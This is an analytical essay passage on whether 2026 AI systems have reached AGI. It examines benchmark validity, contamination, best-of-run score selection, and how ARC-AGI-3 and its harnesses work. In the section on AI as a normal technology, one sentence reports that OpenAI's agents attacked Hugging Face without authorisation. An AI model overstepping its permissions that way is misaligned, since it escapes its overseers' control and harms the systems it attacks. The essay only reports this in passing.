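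Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, draws a different lesson from the same proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He and Marcus roughly agree that the gains will come in verifiable tasks. They disagree about how much important work is verifiable, and Yudkowsky thinks AI research qualifies.

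Marcus leaves open whether the latest systems are general. After OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the system behind them could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither the procedure nor the failure rate, so outsiders couldn't tell which.

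### Marcus's ten tests

Marcus has at least said in advance what would count against him. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage published the terms of a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide. Success should be feasible at a modest cost per task, and Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. They left out physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. Early in 2025, forecasters answering the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

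On 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread by gleem, quotes the remark in full. He soon credited Astra with one or two. The bet has a year left, so the right-hand column below is an informal reading of the evidence, not a ruling.

| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything | Open |
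| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Open; Metaculus forecasters gave 99% for a similar task by 2030 |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without hallucinations | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Partial evidence from ARC-AGI-3, whose games are small and purpose-built |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open |
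| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Open; models write a great deal of code, but this requires that it have no bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Open |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Open |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | The Riemann proof is the nearest case, but a mathematician guided it |
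| Convert arbitrary written proofs into a form a computer can check | Strong partial evidence from the Riemann proof; the test suggested is 20 papers out of 20, from different areas |

The bet requires more than ordinary human ability. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks might be expected of ordinary adults, two require an expert, and four push the limits of the most proficient people. A system that passed the six easier tasks would still need to pass two of the hardest four. Even if it could formalise any proof, it would also have to produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus could therefore win even if a system did all four ordinary tasks as well as most people. Those tasks are a better test of progress towards AGI, and a model that still couldn't reliably follow a film at the end of 2027 would be good evidence for his view.

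Forrester accuses Marcus of shifting the debate to these tests after helping to develop a different definition. Marcus did co-write *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the source of the ten-domain definition. But he and Brundage published the tests in 2024, so he didn't invent them to escape the later definition.

### What researchers thought in early 2025

Many AI researchers agreed with LeCun and Marcus when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed nearly 500 of them for a March 2025 report. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and that 84% considered the neural network architectures behind large models insufficient for AGI.

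The researchers gave these answers before GPT-5 and Astra, and some may have changed their minds since. The question about scaling was also fairly narrow, so a researcher who expected AGI within five years from a language model combined with one new idea could have answered "unlikely" along with LeCun. The survey is better evidence against the claim that larger training runs will be enough for AGI than against the claim that current models are a step toward it.

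Survey results also depend on who answered. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who suggests that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. If so, a survey of mostly academics would overstate scepticism in the field as a whole, and a survey of company staff would understate it.

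### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They argue that a technology changes an economy only after researchers develop a method, companies turn it into useful products, people learn to use them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. A better model speeds up the early stages of this process much more than the later ones.

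They also distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is how much it can change in the world. Power depends on the access and authority that people give the model. In a follow-up essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they conclude that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. A nuclear explosion has immediate, obvious effects, but a company could declare that it had built AGI and little would change by the next day.

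That is roughly what happened in September 2026. When markets opened after Huang's announcement, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, although CoreWeave, a computing company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things to be a good signal of AGI and that real interest rates (rates after inflation) are better. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and companies that expect rapid growth want to borrow. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real rates. Real rates have risen three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of this rise to spending on data centres, but Astra added little to it. In a survey he helped run, most respondents, from members of the public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a point to annual growth.

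Halperin also cites a paper by two MIT economists, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. He reads the drop as disappointment. It could also reflect fear, since he says that worries about AI might drive investors into Treasuries, and heavy buying pushes yields down. Market prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be slow to understand a new technology.

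The argument about slow adoption works better for hospitals and factories than for the companies that build AI. R&D World reports that Greg Brockman told an interviewer new releases had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, forcing people to reorganise their work. He was promoting his own product, but software developers can adopt a new model in an afternoon. If AI research speeds up while everything else adopts AI slowly, capabilities could get far ahead of their visible effects. The distinction between capability and power also assumes that people control what a system can reach, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone's authorisation.

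Even the strongest version of this view is compatible with current models being a step toward AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that a model has most human cognitive abilities and still expect its effects to take decades. They disagree with people who think that reaching AGI would determine what happens next.

### The argument from commercial interest

The AI Now Institute argues that the belief that AGI is near keeps money flowing into computing infrastructure, which favours the few companies that already control it, and gives governments a reason to put off regulation. The belief also, it says, lets companies excuse the faults of current models on the grounds that AGI won't have them. The institute notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told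 Barfield that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off".

Huang's statements fit this account well. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, by which he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. On an earnings call for the quarter to August he called AGI a senseless milestone, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In September he announced that AGI had arrived, without repeating the test he had given Fridman.

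A financial interest makes a claim weaker evidence because it gives someone a reason to make the claim whether or not it's true. Huang's post should therefore change a reader's opinion very little, but it isn't evidence for the opposite conclusion. Ó hÉigeartaigh's suggestion about careers also matters here, because many people at AI companies may have believed in rapid progress before they had any money in it. They could still be wrong, but their financial interest doesn't show that, so a critic would have to find a flaw in their reasoning.

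Critics' claims should be discounted in the same way. LeCun's company benefits if investors lose confidence in language models, and Marcus has a public bet and a long-held position to defend. The best remedy is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word, such as ARC Prize's own tests of Astra.

AI Now also cites, as a warning, the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US government spent about $1 billion in the 1980s. The programme promised general advances in AI, relied on more computing power and data, and failed by its own standards. It shows that governments can spend heavily on an AI promise that fails, but it is weak evidence about whether today's promise will fail, since current models already do many of the things that earlier programmes only promised.

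### Predictions that failed

According to Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human "around the end of next year". Marcus publicly disputed the forecast, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stakes to $10 million. GPT-5, the best system that Hendrycks and his colleagues tested in 2025, fell well short of human level on their scale.

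GPT-5 disappointed many people. Marcus, who had predicted this, told his Royal Society audience that Sam Altman had spent three years campaigning for the model and that it turned out to be "just okay". R&D World calls his verdict charitable given the backlash at its launch. Marcus also said that Meta's Llama 4 "fell off the curve" that scaling was supposed to follow. Both models are fair evidence against the idea that each new release will be a leap, but weaker evidence that progress had stopped. A year later, Marcus himself cited reports that Astra was a genuine advance.

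Some predictions were wrong more about timing than direction. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That didn't happen, but by 2026 he could say that models wrote most of the code at major AI companies. His statement that AGI "could come as early as 2026" is harder to judge, because "could" allows for almost any outcome.

Marcus collected several of these examples, and a critic will naturally remember the enthusiasts' mistakes, but sceptics have made mistakes too. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, bet in 2025 against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal and had conceded by August 2026. Zvi notes that one week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. In these cases, enthusiasts expected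 sweeping advances, such as AI smarter than any person, too early, while sceptics expected particular, checkable results too late. There are too few examples to rule out chance, but we would expect this pattern if current methods were improving much faster on verifiable tasks than on everything else.

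## Whether benchmark scores measure general ability

Enthusiasts point to the tests Astra has passed, and sceptics point to the ones it hasn't. Both treat benchmark scores as evidence about abilities that go well beyond the benchmark. Suppose a model gets 95% on a set of legal questions. Getting from that score to a claim about AGI takes four inferences:

1. The score is accurate, so the model really does answer questions like these well.
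2. It answers them well because it has an ability, such as legal reasoning.
3. It will use the same ability elsewhere, for example in a law firm's daily work.
4. Since it also does well in many other subjects, it is becoming more generally capable.

A high benchmark score may not reflect general ability. The answer key may be wrong, or the model may have seen the answers in training. It may have learned patterns in law exam questions without learning to reason about law. Even a model that reasons well about documents it is given may be unable to find the right ones by itself. And if a model does well in law, mathematics and coding only because it trained heavily on each, we can't infer much about how it would do in other subjects.

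In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Makers of AI benchmarks often don't check for it. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025. Branford and Kraft report in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that more than half of these used a contested definition of what they were measuring or gave no definition. Zhu adds in *One Capability or Many* (2026) that 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. A benchmark without this evidence may still be a good one, but nobody can tell whether a two-point lead is real if it is reported without an estimate of error.

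### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automated tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. In SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark, OpenAI found faults in about 30% of 731 problems.

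Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified lower models' scores by rejecting correct code, while having seen the problems before raises them. The 59.4% fault rate comes from problems that OpenAI picked because models kept failing them, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. If all the others were sound, about 16% of the whole set would be faulty. That is still enough to make comparisons between leading models unreliable, since their scores often differ by only a few points. A model that passes the faulty problems may be remembering the original fix.

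Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. Outsiders can rarely rule it out, because developers don't publish the data. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath by the research organisation Epoch AI, and how the two kept this secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. The first people to read o3's score therefore didn't know that its developer had paid for the test. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, though none of this shows that it broke the promise.

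OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also acknowledges concerns that exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have affected the results. Astra scored 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without those vulnerabilities, according to a company blog post, *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* The new problems may be harder, so exposure may not explain the whole drop. To separate the two effects, a tester would need vulnerabilities of similar difficulty from before and after Astra's training ended.

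### Choosing which score to publish

A developer can also get a better score from a sound test by running it more than once. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, raised this possibility after OpenAI changed several figures in its launch post for Astra. IT之家's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026) reports that an archived copy from 2:23 pm on 3 September listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra. By 5:20 pm the rate was 2%, and four other metrics had changed. Live Science reports that OpenAI later restored the 4.2%, and that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score had risen from 98.6% in the draft for journalists to 99.9% on the live page.

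Most of the edits made Astra look better, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark also went up. OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the harness and the run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of the performance users would get. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said such changes in the last hours before a launch were not rare, according to IT之家. OpenAI's explanation is plausible for most scores, but less reassuring for the hallucination rate, where a change of 2.2 points removes half the errors.

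Reuel and Hardy told Fortune (2026) that a developer could very quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score, a practice the industry calls "benchmaxxing". They also said that Astra's system card (the technical document accompanying the model) didn't always properly explain how OpenAI had run the tests. They didn't show that OpenAI had rerun tests to get the revised figures, but OpenAI's post included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", so choosing the best setting was part of the stated method.

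Choosing the best result raises a score even when the model hasn't improved. Suppose a model's true score is 70%, and chance varies each run's score with a standard deviation of two points. A developer who runs the test five times and publishes the best result will report about 72.3% on average. If the developer runs a competitor's equally good model only once, its own model will appear about 2.3 points ahead on average. Such reruns can't produce a twenty-point lead, but a change of harness can, as the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows. Reporting the best setting is reasonable for customers who can use it, provided the developer has treated every model in the table the same way.

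### Does a reasoning test measure reasoning?

Readers need to know which questions the testers asked to interpret even an accurate score. OpenAI and outside testers both measure "hallucination", but they get very different rates. OpenAI's internal test gives 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, while Live Science reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Both tests show an improvement from Sol to Astra.

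Social scientists have two standard checks for this problem. Convergent validity means that tests of the same thing agree, as two thermometers in one room should. Discriminant validity means that tests of different things agree less. If a barometer always matched the thermometer, it would probably be measuring temperature.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted both checks to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety topics such as bias. They excluded four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median one, and four whose answer format distorted the rankings. They then compared how each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the models.

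Reasoning tests ranked models in much the same order as one another, as they should if they measure the same ability (convergent validity). But knowledge tests often agreed with reasoning tests just as closely. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities. The researchers also predicted whether a model would get an individual question right, assuming either that a pair of tests measured one ability or that each test measured a separate one. For a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, assuming two abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For two reasoning tests, the improvement was 0.016.

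Some of what looks like one broad ability in models could be skill at a type of test. A benchmark's scoring format predicted its similarity to other benchmarks better than its topic did. In a regression that included both, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared scoring format and 0.138 for a shared topic. Tests in which another language model grades free-form answers formed a separate group.

Some benchmarks also seem to measure something other than what they are meant to measure. In BBQ, a popular test of social bias, a model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then be asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias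 tests.

The method can detect real differences between tests. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests ranked models in nearly the opposite order from tests of whether they refuse harmless ones, as the designers intended. The findings also held separately for models released before and after October 2024. But the study included only tests with a single exchange, so it doesn't show whether agent benchmarks have the same problem. The researchers also didn't remove the influence of overall model quality, which might make reasoning and knowledge scores rise together even if the two abilities are distinct.

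### Why scores rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor. Language models show the same pattern. Zhu studied the July 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, before Astra. Across the 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79. In a three-factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

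A large general factor doesn't have to be a general ability. Imagine that training on law improves only a model's law score, and that training on mathematics improves only its mathematics score. Developers do more of both every year:

| Invented model | Released | Law score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 2024 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 2025 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 2025 | 50 | 60 |
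| E | 2026 | 90 | 80 |
| F | 2026 | 80 | 90 |

Across the six models, law and mathematics scores correlate at 0.92, even though no shared ability underlies them. Within any one year, the model that is better at law is worse at mathematics, which anyone comparing only old models with new ones would miss.

Two studies examined how much of the correlation between benchmark scores arises because newer and larger models are better trained at everything at once. In one of them, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of puzzles and questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In a standard analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and it rose with model size. After Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks still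 had a good deal in common.

Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size, and proposes a model of the scores that takes size into account. In that model, the dominant factor splits into three, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But a version without size, which differed from the standard analysis only in how it transformed the scores, gave almost the same split. The transformation, rather than size, therefore seems to be the main cause of the split. Kearns's model predicted held-out tasks somewhat better than an existing method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

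Developers rarely publish the size of frontier models, so Zhu used release date instead. Date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date cut that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the true effect could range from a small rise to a drop of more than 30 points.

Larger and later models may do better at everything because they have more general ability. If so, subtracting the effect of size or date also subtracts some of that ability and understates the enthusiast's case. Zhu acknowledges that the effect of release date includes real progress. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to train a model heavily in one subject and see how far its scores rose in others.

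Zhu also measured how well a single number predicts a test that wasn't used to calculate it. For benchmarks of office work and other economic tasks, the plain average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the differences between models. Using three factors raised this to 81%, although the average did better under some prediction methods. One number therefore explains most of the differences between these models, at least on the kinds of test that leaderboards include.

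The pattern may not be stable either. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer in which the main component of scores on four benchmarks accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but 64% once models that reason at length before answering arrived. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a second ability, but the drop is what we would expect if the newer training methods helped with some tasks much more than others.

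Whether a shared ability underlies the scores matters little to someone who defines AGI by breadth alone, because a system that learned every subject separately would still have that breadth. It does matter for predicting how the system will do on work that nobody has tested.

### How indices disagreed about Astra

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale even when they haven't all taken the same tests. It builds on work by Anson Ho and colleagues, who combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models. The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how sharply scores rise with capability. In simplified form, the predicted score is:

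score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. With a slope of 1, a model of capability 1 should get 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 and 27% on one of difficulty 2. A model of capability 3 should get 95% and 73%. The harder test separates the two models better, so the index can keep rising after scores on easy tests approach their maximum. The method assumes that one kind of capability lies behind every score. A model that is brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at office work gets a single number in between, and where that number falls depends on which tests are included.

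MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that Astra set a record on this index. Epoch's own figures put it at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found no gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on its Intelligence Index, where both models scored 61. Astra beat Sol by two points on the company's Coding Agent Index.

The Intelligence Index stayed level even though the scores behind it changed. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than Sol in Artificial Analysis's tests of workplace tasks, customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, so it must have gained elsewhere. Reynolds suggests detecting such offsetting changes by reporting their average size, ignoring direction, along with the average change. If one score rises by 20 points and another falls by 20, the average change is zero but the average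 size is 20. In one set of experiments that added irrelevant text to test questions, the typical average score moved by less than one point while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven.

The two indices use different tests, so neither has to be wrong. Very hard mathematics, where Astra excelled, can account for much of the difference between the best models on a scale like Epoch's, while Artificial Analysis runs a fixed set of tests itself, under one harness. Over several years, almost any reasonable index will show large gains because models have improved at so many things. But Astra and Sol came out only months apart, and over such a short period the choice of tests can determine whether an index shows any progress. The claim that Astra is better than Sol at hard mathematics is therefore much more certain than the claim that it is more intelligent.

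### Results that don't add up

A developer might respond by gathering evidence for each inference separately. One study could show that a model answers legal questions well, and another that lawyers catch the mistakes in its drafts. Reynolds argues that both findings can be sound and still not support the conclusion people want to draw from them together. He calls this issue projectibility, which is whether observations of some cases justify a particular claim about unobserved cases.

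Findings from benchmark studies may not apply to products because the two can involve different tasks. A benchmark might give the model the relevant documents along with each question, while a law firm's product has to search a database, write a memo and pass it to a lawyer. People can describe both as "legal reasoning", but a good benchmark result doesn't establish that the product's search will find the right cases. Vendors of legal research tools once advertised that the way they built the tools eliminated hallucinations. When researchers tested the tools, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

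Even a small change of task can change how often a model makes serious errors. Reynolds imagines an Ontario firm that will accept serious defects in no more than 3% of memos after a lawyer has reviewed them. Of 200 memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable, 1 has a serious defect, so the firm can be reasonably confident that the true rate is below its limit. Of 200 memos on how much notice an employee should get, 18 do. Pooling them as "employment law" would give a rate of 4.75%, which isn't accurate for either task. The firm learns this by checking its own cases and doesn't use the model's benchmark score in its decision.

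The same difficulty affects tests of AGI that combine scores from many domains. High scores in law, mathematics and coding could mean that a model has general ability, or only that it does well on short tasks with familiar formats and all the information supplied. Both explanations predict high scores on these tests, but only the first predicts that the model would also do well at a month of real work. Adding a fourth subject in the same format wouldn't help distinguish them, but changing the format or length of the tasks might.

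In a total such as Hendrycks and his colleagues' ten-domain percentage, a high mathematics score can also offset a low memory score, but skill in mathematics can't make up for poor memory in a job that requires remembering what happened last week. This is a good reason to publish the score for each domain, and a reason to doubt that any particular percentage marks the arrival of AGI.

### New and private tests

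Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of these criticisms and still point out that models keep passing new tests, including some with private questions. The olympiads and ARC-AGI-3 are examples. If high scores came mainly from leaked answers, they should drop sharply on new questions. Some have, as Astra's did on the rebuilt security benchmark, but many have not. Someone who attributes the whole trend to contamination would need a separate explanation for each of these successes.

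This is a good answer to the charge that models memorise the tests, and it makes wide improvement hard to deny. It doesn't address the worry about format, because a private test with entirely new questions can still resemble older tests in its length, scoring and the information it supplies.

When every existing model fails a test and a later one passes it, the developer may have trained the later model on similar tasks in the meantime, without seeing the actual questions. If an existing model did well on a new kind of test the day the test came out, that would be much stronger evidence of general ability, because nobody could have prepared the model for it. Launch tables seldom contain results like this, since they mostly report how a new model does on tests its developer already knew about.

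## Whether current systems can learn unfamiliar tasks

François Chollet designed his tests to show how a system handles tasks its developer hasn't prepared it for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice. He wanted to measure how much prior knowledge and practice a system needs to become good at something new.

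### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's full definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. In simplified form:

intelligence = (skill gained × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

- **Skill gained** is how well the system ends up doing a range of new tasks.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far those tasks differ from what it has already met.
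- **Prior knowledge** is what it knew about such tasks before it started.
- **Experience** is the practice it needed.

Suppose Ana and Ben have never played cards, and both reach the same standard at a new game, Ana after 10 hands and Ben after 1,000. Ana is more intelligent by this definition. Cara also plays well after 10 hands, but she memorised a strategy guide beforehand, so she gets less credit than Ana.

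Chollet said other definitions could also be valid. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet's definition matters most for tasks that nobody trained the system to do.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each of its 135 environments is a small game with several levels, played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Models are told that they are playing a game and should try to win, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning. One environment is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover this by playing.

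According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left words, numerals and familiar symbols out of the test's games. A player needs only basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and things that act with a purpose, which developmental psychologists think people have from very early in life. Later levels combine rules that the player should have learned on earlier ones. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and use a wider range of rules, so studying the public games gives limited help with the rest.

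The score depends on how many actions a player takes, and thinking between actions is free. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they used and takes the upper median as the human baseline. If five people finished, for example, the baseline is the third best. The model's score for the level is then:

level score = (baseline actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

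In ARC Prize's example, the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, so the model scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. Without the square it would score 10%, which ARC Prize considers too generous to a system that tries things blindly. In official runs, ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model after five times the human number of actions, so this model wouldn't get even the 1%.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0)/15, or about 47%. A score of 47% therefore doesn't mean that a model won 47% of the games.

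### The scores from March to September

When the test came out, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The baseline was then the second-best of ten people, and beating it earned nothing extra. ARC Prize later adopted the upper median as the baseline, along with the 115% maximum, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first in the revised table with 0.50%.

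Progress was slow for a few months. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, then a jump to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) later reported nearly four times Sol's score. ARC Prize had time to test the model at only one level of reasoning effort.

| Date (2026) | Model | Setup | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, as rescored | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
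| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet told Fast Company, when the best scores were below 1%, that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. Because he said this before the scores rose, the rise is more persuasive evidence than it would be if people had decided afterwards that it was important. It also weakens the argument of anyone who cited the March scores as proof that current methods couldn't handle new tasks.

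### What the second harness preserves

The Standard harness keeps a model's visible replies, so the model can take notes, but it discards the model's private reasoning after every action. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost the record of its early moves as well as its reasons for them.

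The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which summarises older material instead of deleting it when the conversation gets too long. Bigio and Sanders had tried both settings on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

Scores from these two setups are easy to compare by mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games, which are easier. The Next Web later pointed out that its own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. On the official setup, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

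### Does the memory belong to the model or the product?

ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, a team at Duke University used a few of the public games to build one around Claude Opus 4.6. In a variant of one game, the model scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. In another game, it scored 0% with or without it. Much of the intelligence in the successful run evidently came from the researchers, whose strategies didn't carry over to the other game. ARC Prize concluded that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task, since the people in its tests had none.

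Those people, though, could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next, rather than having only their notes. Bigio and Sanders argue that OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way, so a test that discards it measures a system nobody uses. Retained reasoning and compaction also don't supply any information about the games, so the model still has to come up with the ideas it remembers.

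Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder reports that, in response to OpenAI's results, he said harnesses built for the benchmark were off limits but general settings available to every API user were fair. He said companies' different settings could make the comparison uneven, but he considers this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The foundation's technical paper had also predicted that companies would build the best harness ideas into their own systems, as happened with step-by-step reasoning.

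In ARC Prize's figures, Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness with reasoning effort set to "none", twice its score at low effort, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. On the Provider Adapter, the same setting scored 96.7%. If "none" switches private reasoning off, the adapter had little of it to preserve, and most of the gain over the Standard harness must have come from keeping a better record of the game.

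The adapter's score is better evidence of whether a system that people can use can work out an unfamiliar game. A system can still count as intelligent if engineers built its general memory separately from the weights. The sceptic is right, though, that Astra could keep any notes on the Standard harness and still fell far short of its best score. Knowing what to write down is part of learning, and the model did it imperfectly.

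### What "human parity" means here

On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that this was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more actions than a person.

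ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the environments means that at least two of the ten people who tried each environment completed it. The human baseline for each level excludes people who failed it. Bigio and Sanders estimate from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48%, whereas Alberto claims that people reliably score over 90%. Bigio and Sanders's employer benefits from a low estimate, but if 48% is about right, Astra probably outscored the average tester even on the Standard harness.

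Counting actions also favours players who think for a long time before they move. The testers were members of the public who received $5 for each game they solved and no bonus for using fewer moves, so pressing a key to see what happened was a sensible way for them to learn. Actions are still a reasonable stand-in for experience in Chollet's formula, and Astra needed remarkably few, but the result doesn't show who learned in less time.

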